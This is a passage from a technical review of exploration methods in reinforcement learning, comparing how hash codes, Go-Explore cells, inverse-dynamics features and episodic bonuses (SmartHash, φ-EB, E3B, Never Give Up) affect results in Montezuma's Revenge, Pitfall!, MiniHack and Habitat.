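| Entry in the code | What changes it |
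|---|---|
| Room number | The agent enters another room |
| Agent's x and y coordinates | The agent moves |
| Beams on or off | Deadly barriers appear and vanish periodically |
| Objects in the first room (doors, skull, key) | Mainly the agent, for example by taking the key |

Most of this code rewards the agent for reaching new places. The objects entry also rewards changing the world, because after the agent takes the key, every position in the first room produces a new code. The beams change without the agent's action, but they have only two settings.

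Granularity affected the score here too. Tang and colleagues divided the coordinates by a grid size and rounded down, so small movements left the code unchanged. The score was 2,598 with a grid size of 1, peaked at 3,533 with a grid size of 10 and fell to 1,921 with a grid size of 60. With a grid size of 10 and twice as much training, the best agent reached 6,600.

They then added one more entry to the code, the locations of the enemies in the first two rooms. In a control version, they kept the entry but filled it with random numbers. The average scores after the longer training were:

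| Extra entry in the code | Score |
|---|---|
| Enemy locations | 1,672 |
| Random values | 3,112 |
| None | 5,661 |

Tang and colleagues write that the agent "enjoys" watching the enemies move at a distance, because their motion constantly produces new states, and "forgets" to enter other rooms. The enemy entry let the agent earn the bonus by staying alive and waiting. Tang and colleagues found the same weakness when they went back to the BASS codes, which clearly separated screens with different enemy locations but gave no special weight to a change of room.

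The better score with the random values is puzzling, because these values make states look new just as the enemies do. Tang and colleagues call the result surprising but don't explain it. Two explanations seem plausible, but both are conjecture.

One explanation concerns where the extra bonus is available. As in the alarm machine of Viteri and colleagues, spreading visits over more counters raises the total bonus. If an entry takes M values equally often, the total for a long stay in one spot rises by a factor of about √M, so 16 values give four times as much. If random values fill the entry in every room, the bonus rises by the same factor everywhere, and new rooms remain as attractive relative to old ones as before. The only harm is that the bonus is larger and fades more slowly. The enemy entry, however, covers only the first two rooms, so it raises the bonus for staying there but not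 for leaving. This explanation assumes that the random values appeared in every room, which Tang and colleagues do not specify.

The other explanation is that an agent can learn to exploit enemies but not random numbers. Enemies move in regular ways, and the policy can read their locations from memory, so it can learn where to wait safely and when to move so that rare combinations come up. The random entry in SmartHash changes regardless of what the agent does, so no behaviour produces rarer numbers than any other. In the alarm machine, the policy with the highest reward did seek out random output, but there the agent's first action decided whether the display ran at all.

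A version with random values only in the first two rooms would help separate these explanations. If it scored as badly as the enemy version, the likelier cause would be where the bonus is available. These results come from five runs per version in a single game where points are rare, so the order of the two lower scores is less certain than their distance from 5,661.

### Relevance to the task

Tang and colleagues conclude that a hash code should group states by their relevance to solving the task, not by how similar they look. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that information an agent needs for choosing its actions can hurt performance when the agent is also rewarded for seeking variety in it. Enemy locations are relevant to the task, since the player dies on touching an enemy, and the policy could read them from memory in all three versions. The score fell when the count also included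 them.

The agent in *Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (Martin, Narayanan S. and colleagues, 2017) estimates the value of a state as a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that describe the state. Martin and colleagues argue that, as a general rule, two states should count as similar only if they share the features that determine value, and that the agent already has these features. A separate representation for exploration, such as a hash code or a model of pixels, may be unrelated to reward.

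Their method, φ-EB, counts how often each feature has taken each value and multiplies the resulting probabilities. After t observations, a feature value that has occurred N times has probability (N + ½)/(t + 1). Suppose there are three yes-or-no features and the agent has observed (0, 1, 0) three times. Each value it has seen has probability 7/8, and each unseen value has 1/8. The unseen combination (1, 1, 0) then has probability 1/8 × 7/8 × 7/8, about 0.1, while (1, 0, 1), in which every value is new, has (1/8)³, about 0.002. With these models, the pseudo-count formula gives counts of about 3.07 for (0, 1, 0), 0.49 for (1, 1, 0) and 0.08 for (1, 0, 1). The corresponding bonuses are 0.57β, 1.43β and 3.63β.

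Martin and colleagues compared this bonus with ε-greedy exploration in five Atari games, using the same features and learning algorithm for both.

| Game | ε-greedy | φ-EB |
|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 399.5 | 2,745.4 |
| Venture | 0.0 | 1,169.2 |
| Frostbite | 1,394.3 | 2,770.1 |
| Q*bert | 3,895.3 | 4,111.8 |
| Freeway | 29.9 | 0.0 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with the bonus visited up to 14 rooms, while the one without it rarely left the first. Each average comes from five training runs in Montezuma's Revenge and Venture, and from two in the other games. The bonus helped in most of these games, but Martin and colleagues did not try counting other features with the same learner, so these results don't establish that value features are better to count.

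Freeway is a counterexample to the simple version of their argument. The agent stood still and collected bonuses for new configurations of traffic. Lowering β from 0.05 to 0.035 fixed this in training, so the balance between bonus and game score was part of the problem. Martin and colleagues also blame the many active features that are irrelevant to the best policy, but the cars are relevant to value because the chicken has to avoid them. As with the enemies in SmartHash, a feature can help predict the score while its changes still earn the agent bonuses for watching.

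### Value features before the first reward

These experiments used Blob-PROST, a ready-made set of features for Atari games, and the agent learned only the features' weights from reward. Most current agents also learn the features themselves, with neural networks, and Martin and colleagues say that it is not obvious how to combine their method with such agents. Learning features from reward is also harder in a game where points are rare. Until the agent finds its first reward, every situation it has encountered has led to a total of zero, and a network can predict that perfectly without telling any two situations apart.

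In *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022) measured feature rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which a network's features vary across states. In games where rewards are rare, such as Montezuma's Revenge, the rank declined during training, and in some agents the features nearly collapsed to a single point. A count based on such features would group most of the game's states together, so its bonus would hardly differ from one room to another.

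To prevent the collapse, Lyle and colleagues added ten outputs to the network and trained them to keep matching scaled-up copies of their initial values. With this change, an agent that explored only by ε-greedy and had never scored in Montezuma's Revenge began to score, and late in training it overtook the stronger agent Rainbow. So poor features were part of what had held it back. However, the distinctions this method preserves come from the network's random initial weights, so they don't indicate which differences between states the task will reward.

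The same problem appears in an exact definition of task relevance, the bisimulation metric. For a fixed policy, it sets the distance between two states to

d(s₁, s₂) = c_R |r₁ − r₂| + c_T W(P₁, P₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the expected immediate rewards, and W is the distance between the next-state distributions P₁ and P₂, measured with d. The constants c_R and c_T weight the reward difference and W, respectively, and c_T is below 1. Let D be the largest distance between any two states and Δ the largest difference in reward. No distance can exceed c_R Δ + c_T D, so D is at most c_R Δ/(1 − c_T). If the agent has received no reward, Δ is 0, so every distance is also 0.

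Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, warn that an agent with rare rewards may for this reason merge states it should keep apart, and they name Montezuma's Revenge as a game with such rewards. In the room with the door and the vase, a robot whose only reward lies beyond the door would treat the open door and the shut door as the same state until it had gone through it.

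*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid the collapse by replacing the actual reward in this formula with a prediction that includes random error. It proves that the largest distance between unrewarded states then stays above zero on average. Its bonus is based on how far a state lies from the average of recent ones, not on a count. The method did well in simulated robot tasks with rare rewards, with success rates of 98.4% for pushing an object back and 87.9% for pulling one with a stick, over three runs each. But the separation in the proof comes from the noise in the predictions, which carries no information about the task. In mazes without reward, the agent also covered more ground than with earlier methods, reaching 87% of one maze against 71% for the best of them. In those mazes it worked directly from low-dimensional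 states supplied by the maze, so its success there cannot have come from features learned from reward.

Before the agent receives its first reward, knowledge of which features are relevant has to come from something other than the reward. For SmartHash, people worked out which bytes held the room, the doors and the key. Go-Explore's most successful versions rely on similar knowledge to group states by position, room and keys.

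## The cells that Go-Explore keeps in its archive

*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) also depends on a rule for which states count as the same, but it gives the agent no bonus for reaching a new state. It groups states into cells and keeps an archive with one entry per cell. The search can restart from each new cell, so the way states are grouped determines which discoveries the search keeps and builds on.

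### Choose, return, explore, store

The archive begins with the starting state alone, and the search then repeats a four-step loop:

1. It draws a cell from the archive at random, giving promising cells a higher probability.
2. It returns to that cell, usually by reloading a saved copy of the simulator.
3. It explores from there with random actions, 100 of them in Atari games, and repeats the previous action 95% of the time.
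4. It stores every new cell it has passed through, along with the route from the start, the score and the simulator's state. For a cell already in the archive, the new route replaces the old one if it has a higher score, or the same score in fewer steps.

In the simplest version for Montezuma's Revenge, the weight of a cell in the draw is almost exactly

1 + 0.1/√(c + 0.001) + 0.3/√(v + 0.001)

where c is how often the search has chosen the cell and v is how often it has come across it. A cell that the search has seen once and never chosen has a weight of about 4.5. One that it has seen 10,000 times and chosen 100 times has a weight of about 1.01, so the new cell is 4.4 times as likely to come up. Because of the constant 1, no cell ever drops out of the draw.

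The counts affect only where exploration starts and are never part of a reward. Ecoffet and colleagues designed the method this way to avoid two problems they see in exploration bonuses. The first is detachment. For example, an agent might start between two mazes, explore half of the western one and then drift into the eastern one. By the time it has used up the bonus in the east, the path back to the unexplored part of the west gives almost no bonus, and the agent may no longer be able to follow it. Go-Explore can still return to the edge of the unexplored part because its archive keeps the cells there.

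The second problem is derailment. Most agents explore by mixing random actions into everything they do, even on the way to a promising place. If a route needs 100 exact actions and each has a 5% chance of going wrong, the agent completes it in 0.6% of attempts. Go-Explore adds no random actions until it reaches that place.

A stored route is only a list of actions, so it fails when the timing of the game varies. A second phase therefore trains a neural network to play the game reliably. The network starts near the end of a stored route and practises until it matches the route's score, then starts from a slightly earlier point, and so on back to the beginning. It learns from game points alone, so the cells influence the trained network only through the routes the search found.

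### A shrunken screen or a list of facts

Ecoffet and colleagues compared two kinds of cell. The first uses no explicit knowledge of the game. The program converts the frame to greyscale, shrinks it to 11 × 8 squares and reduces it to eight shades. Each square averages about 380 original pixels, so a key's disappearance creates a new cell only if it changes the shade of at least one square. They chose the size and the number of shades by trying many settings, so these cells were still tuned to the task.

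The second kind of cell combines the level, the room, the player's position on a grid of 16 × 16-pixel squares, and the rooms where the player found the keys it holds. Simple hand-written detectors extract all of this from the screen. For Pitfall!, where the player searches 255 jungle rooms for treasure, the cell contains only the position and the room.

The keys multiply the number of cells. Suppose the player can reach three rooms, each with 60 grid squares, and two of the rooms contain a key.

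| Keys the player has been able to hold | Cells with position, room and keys | Cells with position and room only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 180 |
| The first key | 360 | 180 |
| Either key, or both | 720 | 180 |

Once the player holds the first key, every square in all three rooms gives a new cell, including squares it has crossed hundreds of times. SmartHash had this effect only in the first room. With the cells used for Pitfall!, the player reaches a new cell only by travelling, not by picking something up.

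The selection rule for Montezuma's Revenge favours keys even more strongly. A cell's weight rises by 10 if the archive has no cell at the same place with more keys, by 0.3 for each missing horizontal neighbour and by 0.1 for each missing vertical one. In the example with one key, and ignoring missing neighbours, the 180 squares with the key have a weight of 11 each and the 180 without it have a weight of 1 each, so about 92% of draws start with the key in hand. The best settings in this version gave all the visit counts a weight of zero, so the only part of counting left was whether a cell was already in the archive.

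Neither design records whether a door is open. Opening a door in Montezuma's Revenge uses up the key, which puts the player in a cell for that square without the key, and the archive usually already contains that cell. But opening the door also earns points, so the higher-scoring route replaces the old entry and the archive keeps the open door. Treasure in Pitfall! is preserved in the same way. After the search had found nearly all the cells it would find, its best score kept rising for about another billion frames as better routes to the same cells replaced worse ones. The archive therefore preserves some changes that φ ignores, if the game rewards them.

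### Scores with and without game knowledge

*Go-Explore* appeared in 2019. *First return, then explore*, published in *Nature* in 2021, revised the method and added a variant that travels back to its cells. The table gives the final agents' average scores under random delays and repeated actions.

| Version | Cells | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Shrunken screen | 43,763 | No points found |
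| 2019 | Game knowledge | 666,474 | 59,494 |
| 2021 | Shrunken screen, automatic settings | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| 2021 | Game knowledge | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| 2021, travelling back | Game knowledge | 97,728 | 20,093 |

Before 2019, the best agents without human demonstrations averaged about 11,500 in Montezuma's Revenge, and none averaged above zero in Pitfall!. Human experts score 34,900 and 47,821, respectively. Comparing Go-Explore with earlier agents is not entirely fair, because its first four versions searched a game without randomness, while most earlier agents faced randomness throughout training.

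For Montezuma's Revenge, the gap in results between the two kinds of cell overstates the effect of φ, because adding game knowledge also changed the selection rule. The rule could then favour cells that had missing neighbours, held extra keys or were on higher levels. The preference for higher levels mattered because a bug lets the player stay in the treasure room indefinitely while gems worth 1,000 points keep appearing. Of the 57 runs with shrunken screens that solved the first level, 51 had a best route that exploited the bug, and Ecoffet and colleagues had to filter those routes out. The runs with game knowledge moved on to new levels instead.

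Pitfall! gives a cleaner comparison because both kinds of cell used the same selection weight, 1/√(v + 1), in the 2021 experiments. Go-Explore still scored about 15 times higher with the knowledge-based cells, probably because many of Pitfall!'s rooms look almost identical. Shrinking the screen puts these rooms in the same cell unless the cell also includes the room number. In 2019, the search with shrunken screens stalled at about 22 rooms. Using 16 shades instead of eight raised this to as many as 30, but the archive then outgrew the machine's 50 gigabytes of memory. With cells based on position and room, the search reached all 255 rooms.

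### Automatic settings and a robot's cells

The 2021 version chooses the width, height and number of shades while the search runs. It takes a sample of recent frames, tries different settings on it and picks those with the highest value of

O = H/√(|n/T − 1| + 1)

where n is the number of cells that the sample falls into, T is a target number, and H measures how evenly the frames are spread over the cells. H is 1 for a perfectly even spread and lower for an uneven one. If the target is 100, an even spread over 100 cells gives O = 1, and an even spread over 400 gives O = 0.5. The search repeats this at intervals and converts the archive to the new settings.

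This procedure addresses the problem of codes that are too coarse or too fine, and the new version did find points in Pitfall!. But the formula measures only how many groups the frames form and how evenly the frames are spread among them, so cells that track a moving enemy could score as well as cells that track a key.

*First return, then explore* also tested a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. The only reward came when the object reached the right shelf. A cell recorded

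- the position of the gripper, in cubes half a metre wide
- whether the gripper was touching or grasping the object
- whether the object was on the target shelf
- for the two closed shelves, how far the door and the latch had moved.

The last entry changes after the door or latch has moved half a centimetre, and then every 20 centimetres. Moving the gripper through empty space yields only a few new cells at this resolution, so the robot has to grasp the object or open a door to find many more. Unlike with the Atari cells, changes to the world count as new even when the task gives no reward for them.

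The same experiment compared the archive with a bonus. A standard learning agent received a bonus of 1/√n for the same cells and trained for two billion frames per run, while the archive search ran for 20 million. The search found successful routes for every shelf. The agent with the bonus never obtained a reward from the task and reached only a fraction of the cells. In all 20 of the runs examined in detail, the agent discovered how to grasp the object, but in 18 of them grasping was at least ten times rarer than touching, even though its low count made its bonus high. The agent's failure to grasp reliably despite this bonus fits the idea of derailment. However, the search could reload the simulator in the middle of a grasp, so the experiment does not show how much of the difference comes from remembering cells and how much from reloading them.

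### What reloading does to the cost of breaking things

Reloading also keeps irreversible actions from limiting the search. Suppose the robot in the room with the vase searches this way, with cells made up of its position, the door and the vase. In one run it breaks the vase, and the search stores the new cell. Every earlier cell with the vase intact is still in the archive with its saved state, so the next run can start from one of them. Breaking the vase therefore gives the search a set of new cells and uses only a few steps. Without a saved state, the robot could no longer reach the cells with the vase intact that it had not yet visited.

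If the cells record only position, reloading a saved state can carry damage into later searches. The archive keeps one route per cell, and when two routes have equal scores, it keeps the shorter one. If the shortest route to a corner goes through the vase, it replaces the route that goes around the vase. Every later search from that corner then starts with the vase broken.

Ecoffet and colleagues describe a related problem with risk. Suppose a robot has to cross a busy highway, and there is a safe bridge some distance away. Because the search saves its progress after each lucky step, it will eventually find a way straight through the traffic. This route is shorter, so it replaces the one over the bridge, although no robot could follow it reliably in new traffic. Ecoffet and colleagues also suggest that the search could collect many different catastrophes in a simulator, where failure is harmless,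 to help train agents to act more carefully in the real world.

The variant that travels back learns a policy for reaching cells. At the start of each episode, it uses a novelty count to choose a cell from the archive. The agent then follows the stored sequence of cells towards it, with a reward of 1 for each cell it reaches on the way and 3 for the last. If the agent breaks something on the way, the damage lasts for the rest of the episode and may block the route. The program ends an episode after a long period without progress, partly because the agent may have reached a state it cannot continue from. On the highway, this agent would have to repeat the crossing in different traffic each time, so it is more likely to learn to use the bridge.

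The policy also helped with exploration. After it reached a goal, giving it further goals led to about four times as many new cells as taking random actions. Its lower scores in the table are partly due to different rules, as its episodes in Montezuma's Revenge ended at the first death.

An irreversible action hinders the agent more when it has to travel back to a cell, but only until the next reset. Before the researchers introduced the rule about the first death, the agent had learned to sacrifice lives in Montezuma's Revenge to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance faster, because losing a life carried no penalty. If an agent worked in a single world without resets, its irreversible actions would make some cells in its archive permanently unreachable.

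### Learned spaces and a language model's judgement

*Exploration Based Language Learning for Text-Based Games* (2020) offers an early alternative to hand-made cells by building each cell from the text a game displays. It turns each word into a list of numbers, adds the lists together and appends the current score. Scoring points therefore turns every familiar description into a new cell, just as picking up a key does for familiar locations in Montezuma's Revenge.

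In *Cell-Free Latent Go-Explore*, Gallouédec and Dellandréa (2022) replace the cells with a learned space in which similar observations lie close together. They warn that Go-Explore can fail to explore at all if its cells are not informative enough. Their version reached more of the environment than leading methods in several hard tasks, including Montezuma's Revenge. It avoids hand-made cells, but the search still can't detect anything the learned space leaves out.

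*Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2024) uses a language model, GPT-4 in the experiments, to make the decisions. The model reads a list of archived states, picks the most promising one, and chooses the actions to try from there. It also decides whether each new state is "interestingly new", meaning novel and either relevant to the task or a possible stepping stone. In larger environments, the program can instead store every new state first and then use the model to choose which to remove. Like the original, the method relies on a simulator that can restore earlier states.

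In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Lu and colleagues' method solved all 100 test problems within 150 operations, on average 70.8% faster than depth-first search, which follows each line of play to its end before trying another. Each problem has at most 1,152 sequences of operations, so plain search also succeeds eventually, and the method's advantage is speed. They found a stronger result in a text game where the player has to find a coin at the end of a long path, and only their method discovered the long optimal solutions.

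A language model can recognize a discovery that no designer anticipated, such as an unexpected object, but there is no longer a φ that anyone can inspect. With the 16 × 16 grid, a designer can work out beforehand that taking a key makes every square new. With a prompt about interestingness, the designer has to run the model to find out whether a broken vase would enter the archive, and the answer may depend on the text the model has already processed. *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (2025) criticizes the idea of a "promising" state as ill-defined and instead has its language model choose states using a global model of the environment.

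*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) selects states from its archive by reward plus an exploration bonus that shrinks with visits. Exploring from a state also raises the visit counts of all its ancestors, so the search moves to other branches. Apart from the initial states, the archive keeps only the 1,000 states with the highest reward. It therefore soon drops a new state with low reward, whereas Go-Explore would have kept it as a new cell.

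*TopoExplore* (Carlson, 2026) keeps Go-Explore's cells and adds one term to their weights. An unvisited region completely surrounded by visited cells may be solid, or it may be a room with an undiscovered entrance. The new term gives extra weight to the cells around the region's edge, with more weight for larger regions. Each attempt from a cell lowers that cell's share of this extra weight, and after enough attempts the search treats the region as sealed. TopoExplore found the goal in 167 of 189 small test worlds, compared with 152 for plain Go-Explore. In worlds where both succeeded, TopoExplore took a median of 126,000 steps and Go-Explore took 186,000. The score in Montezuma's Revenge did not change, because the search rarely surrounds a room there without entering it.

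The added term favours going to new places, and it can work without reloading. Carlson also built an explorer for simulated homes. It perceives only depth and walks to every target. A navigation model trained on the explorer's routes succeeded 58% more often in unfamiliar homes than one trained on shortest-path demonstrations.

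## Counts that fail on clocks and noise, and features limited to what the agent controls

A Go-Explore cell made of position, room and keys leaves out everything on the screen that changes on its own. A count over whole observations includes those changes, so a single clock can make the count useless. In *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found this problem in NovelD, a 2021 method that had done well in simpler grid worlds. It failed on all but two of the 16 MiniHack tasks they tested.

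### A clock that makes every observation new

NovelD's bonus for moving from observation s to observation s′ is

b = max(e(s′) − 0.1e(s), 0) × 1[n(s′) = 1]

The first factor measures lifetime novelty using e, the error of random network distillation, which falls as an observation becomes familiar over training. The second factor is 1 the first time s′ occurs in an episode and 0 otherwise. This stops the agent from collecting the bonus repeatedly by stepping back and forth between a familiar place and a less familiar one.

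A MiniHack observation consists of a map made of symbols, a list of the character's statistics, and a text message. The statistics include a time counter that goes up by one each turn, so no two observations in an episode are the same, except in rare cases when game time does not advance, such as when the agent walks into a wall. The second factor is therefore 1 at almost every step, and NovelD behaves as if the factor were missing. When Henaff and colleagues removed the factor in MiniGrid, where the observations are symbolic maps, NovelD failed to learn there too.

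The clock makes every place equally new, so the episodic count no longer rewards one route more than another. The moving enemies in SmartHash, by contrast, draw the agent to particular places.

### Position, messages or the map

Henaff and colleagues then based NovelD's episodic count on one part of the observation at a time. In nine of the 16 tasks, the agent mainly has to navigate rooms, labyrinths or lava, and in the other seven it has to use an object, such as a wand or a potion.

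Counting positions worked very well on the navigation tasks and failed on all seven object tasks. Picking up a wand, selecting it and choosing where to point it all leave the agent on the same square, so these actions earn no bonus. Counting messages had the opposite result. In the wand task, the game displays a message that the agent sees a brass wand, then one that it is carrying the wand, and then a prompt to choose what to zap. Each necessary step produces a new message, which earns a bonus. But counting messages failed completely on most navigation tasks, because almost the only message is that the agent has hit a wall.

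Counting the symbolic map did poorly on the object tasks, and on the navigation tasks its success depended on small details. In one task with six rooms, it succeeded if all the doors were open from the start, because the map then changed only when the agent moved, so counting maps was much the same as counting positions. It failed if the doors started closed, because opening a door changes a symbol on the map, which makes every square the agent has already visited count as new again. With five doors, each square can count as new up to 32 times. The robot that changes something in the room and then drives around again gets the same mixed bonus, and here the repeated tours led the agent away from the goal. Counting maps also failed in a large labyrinth that appears on the map only as the agent explores it, although counting positions succeeded there.

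Henaff and colleagues (2023) tested related tasks and found that, with new maps in every episode and locked doors that the agent has to kick down, an episodic count of positions averaged 0.93 and a lifetime count averaged −0.23. In a task where the agent must find a key and open a door, counting messages scored 0.97 with a lifetime count and 0.89 with an episodic one, while counting positions did not solve the task with either.

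They explain the difference by whether the same items are valuable on every map. They define an item's value as the lowest optimal value among the states that share it, and compare these values between maps using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the pattern is identical. In the task with several rooms, the average similarity was 0.20 for positions and 0.95 for messages. With fewer maps in rotation, the similarity for positions was higher and the lifetime count did better.

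### Features that identify the last action

To avoid choosing φ by hand for each task, Henaff and colleagues developed E3B, which learns it through inverse dynamics. One neural network, φ, turns each observation into a list of numbers. A second network receives the lists for two successive observations, s and s′, and estimates the probability of each action the agent could have taken between them. Both networks train to minimize

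−log p(a | φ(s), φ(s′))

where a is the action the agent actually took. The loss is 0.11 if they give that action a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if they give it 0.1. The colour of a passing car does not help to tell whether the robot turned left or right, so training gives φ no reason to record it. The same is true of a clock that advances whatever the agent does.

These features vary continuously, so exact repeats are rare and a table of counts would be of little use. E3B instead uses an elliptical bonus,

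b(s) = φ(s)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(s), with C = Σ φ(sᵢ)φ(sᵢ)ᵀ + λI

The sum runs over the earlier observations in the episode. Each term is an outer product, a table of the products of every pair of features. I is the identity matrix, and λ, which is 0.1 in the MiniHack experiments, ensures that C has an inverse from the start.

With one-hot features, this becomes an ordinary count. In a one-hot list, the entry for the current item is 1 and all others are 0, so each outer product contains a single 1, on the diagonal. After n occurrences of an item, its diagonal entry in C is n + λ, and the bonus is

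b = 1/(n + λ)

For λ = 0.1, the bonus is 10 at the first occurrence, 0.91 at the second, 0.48 at the third and 0.24 at the fifth. After the first occurrence, it is roughly 1/n, the square of the more common 1/√n bonus.

With other features, the bonus depends on how much the episode has already varied in the direction of the current features. If the agent has observed the features (1, 0) four times, C has 4.1 and 0.1 on its diagonal. Observing (1, 0) again earns 0.24, (0, 1) earns 10, and (0.7, 0.7) earns about 5. This also weakens the effect of a clock. If the time t were a feature, unrelated to the others, it would add about t² divided by the sum of the earlier squares, or roughly 3/t, to the bonus. By step 100 that is only 0.03, whereas in a table of exact observations, every step would still count as new.

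But the formula alone is not enough. E3B did significantly worse on MiniHack when φ was a fixed random network or shared its features with the policy. It also did worse when C accumulated over all of training. The full method beat every other method tested across the 16 tasks, including versions of NovelD with hand-chosen features, even though it received the whole observation, including the clock. Each result comes from five runs per task.

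E3B and two earlier methods found the goal in two versions of a first-person game with rare rewards. Henaff and colleagues also trained agents in Habitat, a simulator with realistic copies of 1,000 real interiors, with exploration bonuses as the only reward. In homes not used in training, the E3B agent saw significantly more of the floor plan than agents using NovelD, random network distillation or prediction errors. These agents could only move forward, turn or end the episode, so they could earn the bonus only by going to new places and looking around.

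E3B has no lifetime bonus, and the 2023 study tested ways of including one. Summing the two bonuses gave no meaningful improvement on MiniHack, but multiplying E3B's bonus by that of random network distillation or NovelD raised the median score significantly. Henaff and colleagues suggest that this is because a lifetime bonus shrinks during training, while an episodic one resets each episode. The lifetime bonus soon becomes too small to matter in a sum, but it still changes the relative size of the rewards in a product.

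In Habitat, the product beat random network distillation but not E3B alone. In Montezuma's Revenge, E3B alone did poorly and the product nearly matched random network distillation. Henaff and colleagues used a fixed random network as φ for Montezuma's Revenge because it worked better than inverse dynamics, so the results from that game are little evidence about controllable features.

### Counting the location of what the agent controls

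An earlier method, from *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2018), uses inverse dynamics to find the agent on the screen and then counts how often it visits each location. The method divides the screen into a 9 × 9 grid. A network predicts the agent's last action from each square, then combines these predictions using weights that add up to 1. To predict well, the network has to put most of the weight on squares that depend on the action. In Freeway, these are the squares with the chicken, not the cars. The method takes the square with the largest weight as the agent's location, and this estimate was typically one or two squares from the true location.

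Each counted item combines this location with a code for the room and the points scored so far in the episode. The score is included because the location alone would not show whether the agent has the key in Montezuma's Revenge. Taking the key earns 100 points, so a total of 100 in the first room means the agent has it, and every square of the room then counts as new. If the key earned no points, the count would not register this change.

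The scores below are the highest averages over 100 million steps, from three runs per game, all with the same learning algorithm. The true location in the last column comes from the console's memory.

| Game | No bonus | SimHash of pixels | Learned location | True location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 7.2 | 0.0 | 34.0 | 34.0 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 13 | 412 | 6,635 | 6,600 |
| Private Eye | 574 | 276 | 5,316 | 24,296 |
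| Venture | 0 | 31 | 204 | 1,100 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the learned location was as useful as the true one. With a stronger learning algorithm and five times as many steps, the score rose to 11,618, compared with 29 for the same algorithm without the bonus. The learned location did much worse than the true one in Venture and in Private Eye, where many rooms look alike. The comparison with SimHash does not isolate the benefit of counting a location, because the SimHash version also lacked the room code and the points.

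### Never Give Up and the disco maze

Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, do not reduce the inverse-dynamics features to a location. They store the full list of features for every observation in a memory that empties at the start of each episode. The episodic bonus is

1/(√(Σ K) + 0.001), with K = 0.001/(d²/m² + 0.001)

The sum runs over the nearest stored items, where d is the distance to each and m² is a running average of squared distances that sets the scale. An exact match adds 1 to the sum, an item at a tenth of the typical distance m adds 0.09, and one at distance m adds only 0.001. The sum therefore serves as a pseudo-count, and four exact matches give a bonus of about 0.5. A lifetime term based on random network distillation then multiplies the bonus by a factor between 1 and 5.

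Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tested whether the features matter in a maze of 21 × 21 squares, where every piece of wall changes colour at random at each step. The agent received no reward except the bonus, and touching a wall ended the episode. With inverse-dynamics features, it learned to follow each corridor to its end and then backtrack, often for dozens of steps, to reach an unexplored branch. With fixed random features, or with random network distillation, it learned only to avoid the walls. It could keep earning the bonus by moving back and forth between two squares, because the changing colours made each step look new.

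In Pitfall!, the full agent averaged 8,400 points and 46 rooms visited per episode. According to the paper, it was the first agent to score in that game without demonstrations, hand-made features or saved states. A simpler version that learned a single policy scored 15,200 points without the lifetime term and 9,400 with it, although the three runs varied widely. But in Montezuma's Revenge, the lifetime term raised the simpler version's score from 3,000 to 8,700.

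Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues suggest the on-screen timer as one explanation for the result on Pitfall!. Random network distillation works on the image, so the running clock may have made familiar rooms look new. Filtering the clock out of the episodic features doesn't prevent this if the lifetime term still includes it. They also point out that many rooms look alike and that such agents tend to linger near danger.

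Henaff and colleagues (2023) found that the memory-based bonus did considerably worse on MiniHack than E3B's, even with NovelD's lifetime term added. They suspect that a single feature with large values can dominate plain distances, whereas the matrix C adjusts for each feature's scale.

### What the action filter keeps and loses

The disco maze shows that inverse-dynamics features can ignore much passive change (change the agent doesn't cause). But the bonus can still reward changes in the agent's view as well as changes in the world. In the room with the window, the network has to distinguish a left turn of the camera from a right turn, so the features must record which way the view shifted. A robot can then earn bonuses by looking around, even if its features ignore every passing car.

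Some actions also produce information without changing anything. The original versions of MiniHack's object tasks allow 78 actions. If the agent tries to pay when no shopkeeper is present, or to fight when there is no enemy, the game displays a message specific to that action. Agents rewarded for new messages learned to trigger one after another. Henaff and colleagues saw similar behaviour with E3B and suspect that φ retains information about the messages because they reveal which action the agent took. None of the methods solved the tasks until the researchers removed the irrelevant actions, as they did for the results above.

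The features can also omit changes that matter. Suppose the robot knocks over the vase while driving forward. The robot's own movement is enough to identify the action as "drive forward", so the broken pieces do not improve the prediction, and φ can omit them. The vase would then have no effect on the bonus, just as when only positions are counted. Whether φ has to include the door depends on the robot's controls. If "open the door" is a separate action, the door's movement may be the only sign of it, in which case φ has to include the door. φ may not need to include it if the robot opens the door by driving into it.

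Delayed effects are harder still. Suppose a switch opens a gate ten steps later. The gate has not moved when the robot presses the switch, and by the time it opens, the robot's latest action can't be inferred from the gate's movement. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues acknowledge that the consequences of an action may take more than two consecutive steps to appear.

The loss also does not penalize φ for keeping unnecessary details. A network that recorded the entire image could predict actions just as well, at least on its training data. Inverse dynamics therefore trains φ to keep the information needed to predict actions but does not guarantee that φ discards the rest.

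### Noisy televisions and learning progress

The "noisy-television problem" is an agent's attraction to randomness that it cannot learn to predict. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* distinguishes two forms. In the first, the television is already on, like the flashing walls of the disco maze. In the second, the agent holds the remote control, and one of its actions turns on the noise. Inverse dynamics is a natural remedy for the first form. In the second, the sudden noise is evidence of which action the agent took, so training encourages the features to keep some trace of the noise.

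An experiment in the paper is consistent with this concern. A simulated car can move back and forth in a valley, and an extra control freezes the car and replaces its observations with random numbers. The table shows how much of the space of positions and speeds each method covered during training, averaged over five runs.

| Basis of the bonus | Without the noise control | With it |
|---|---|---|
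| Prediction error on inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |

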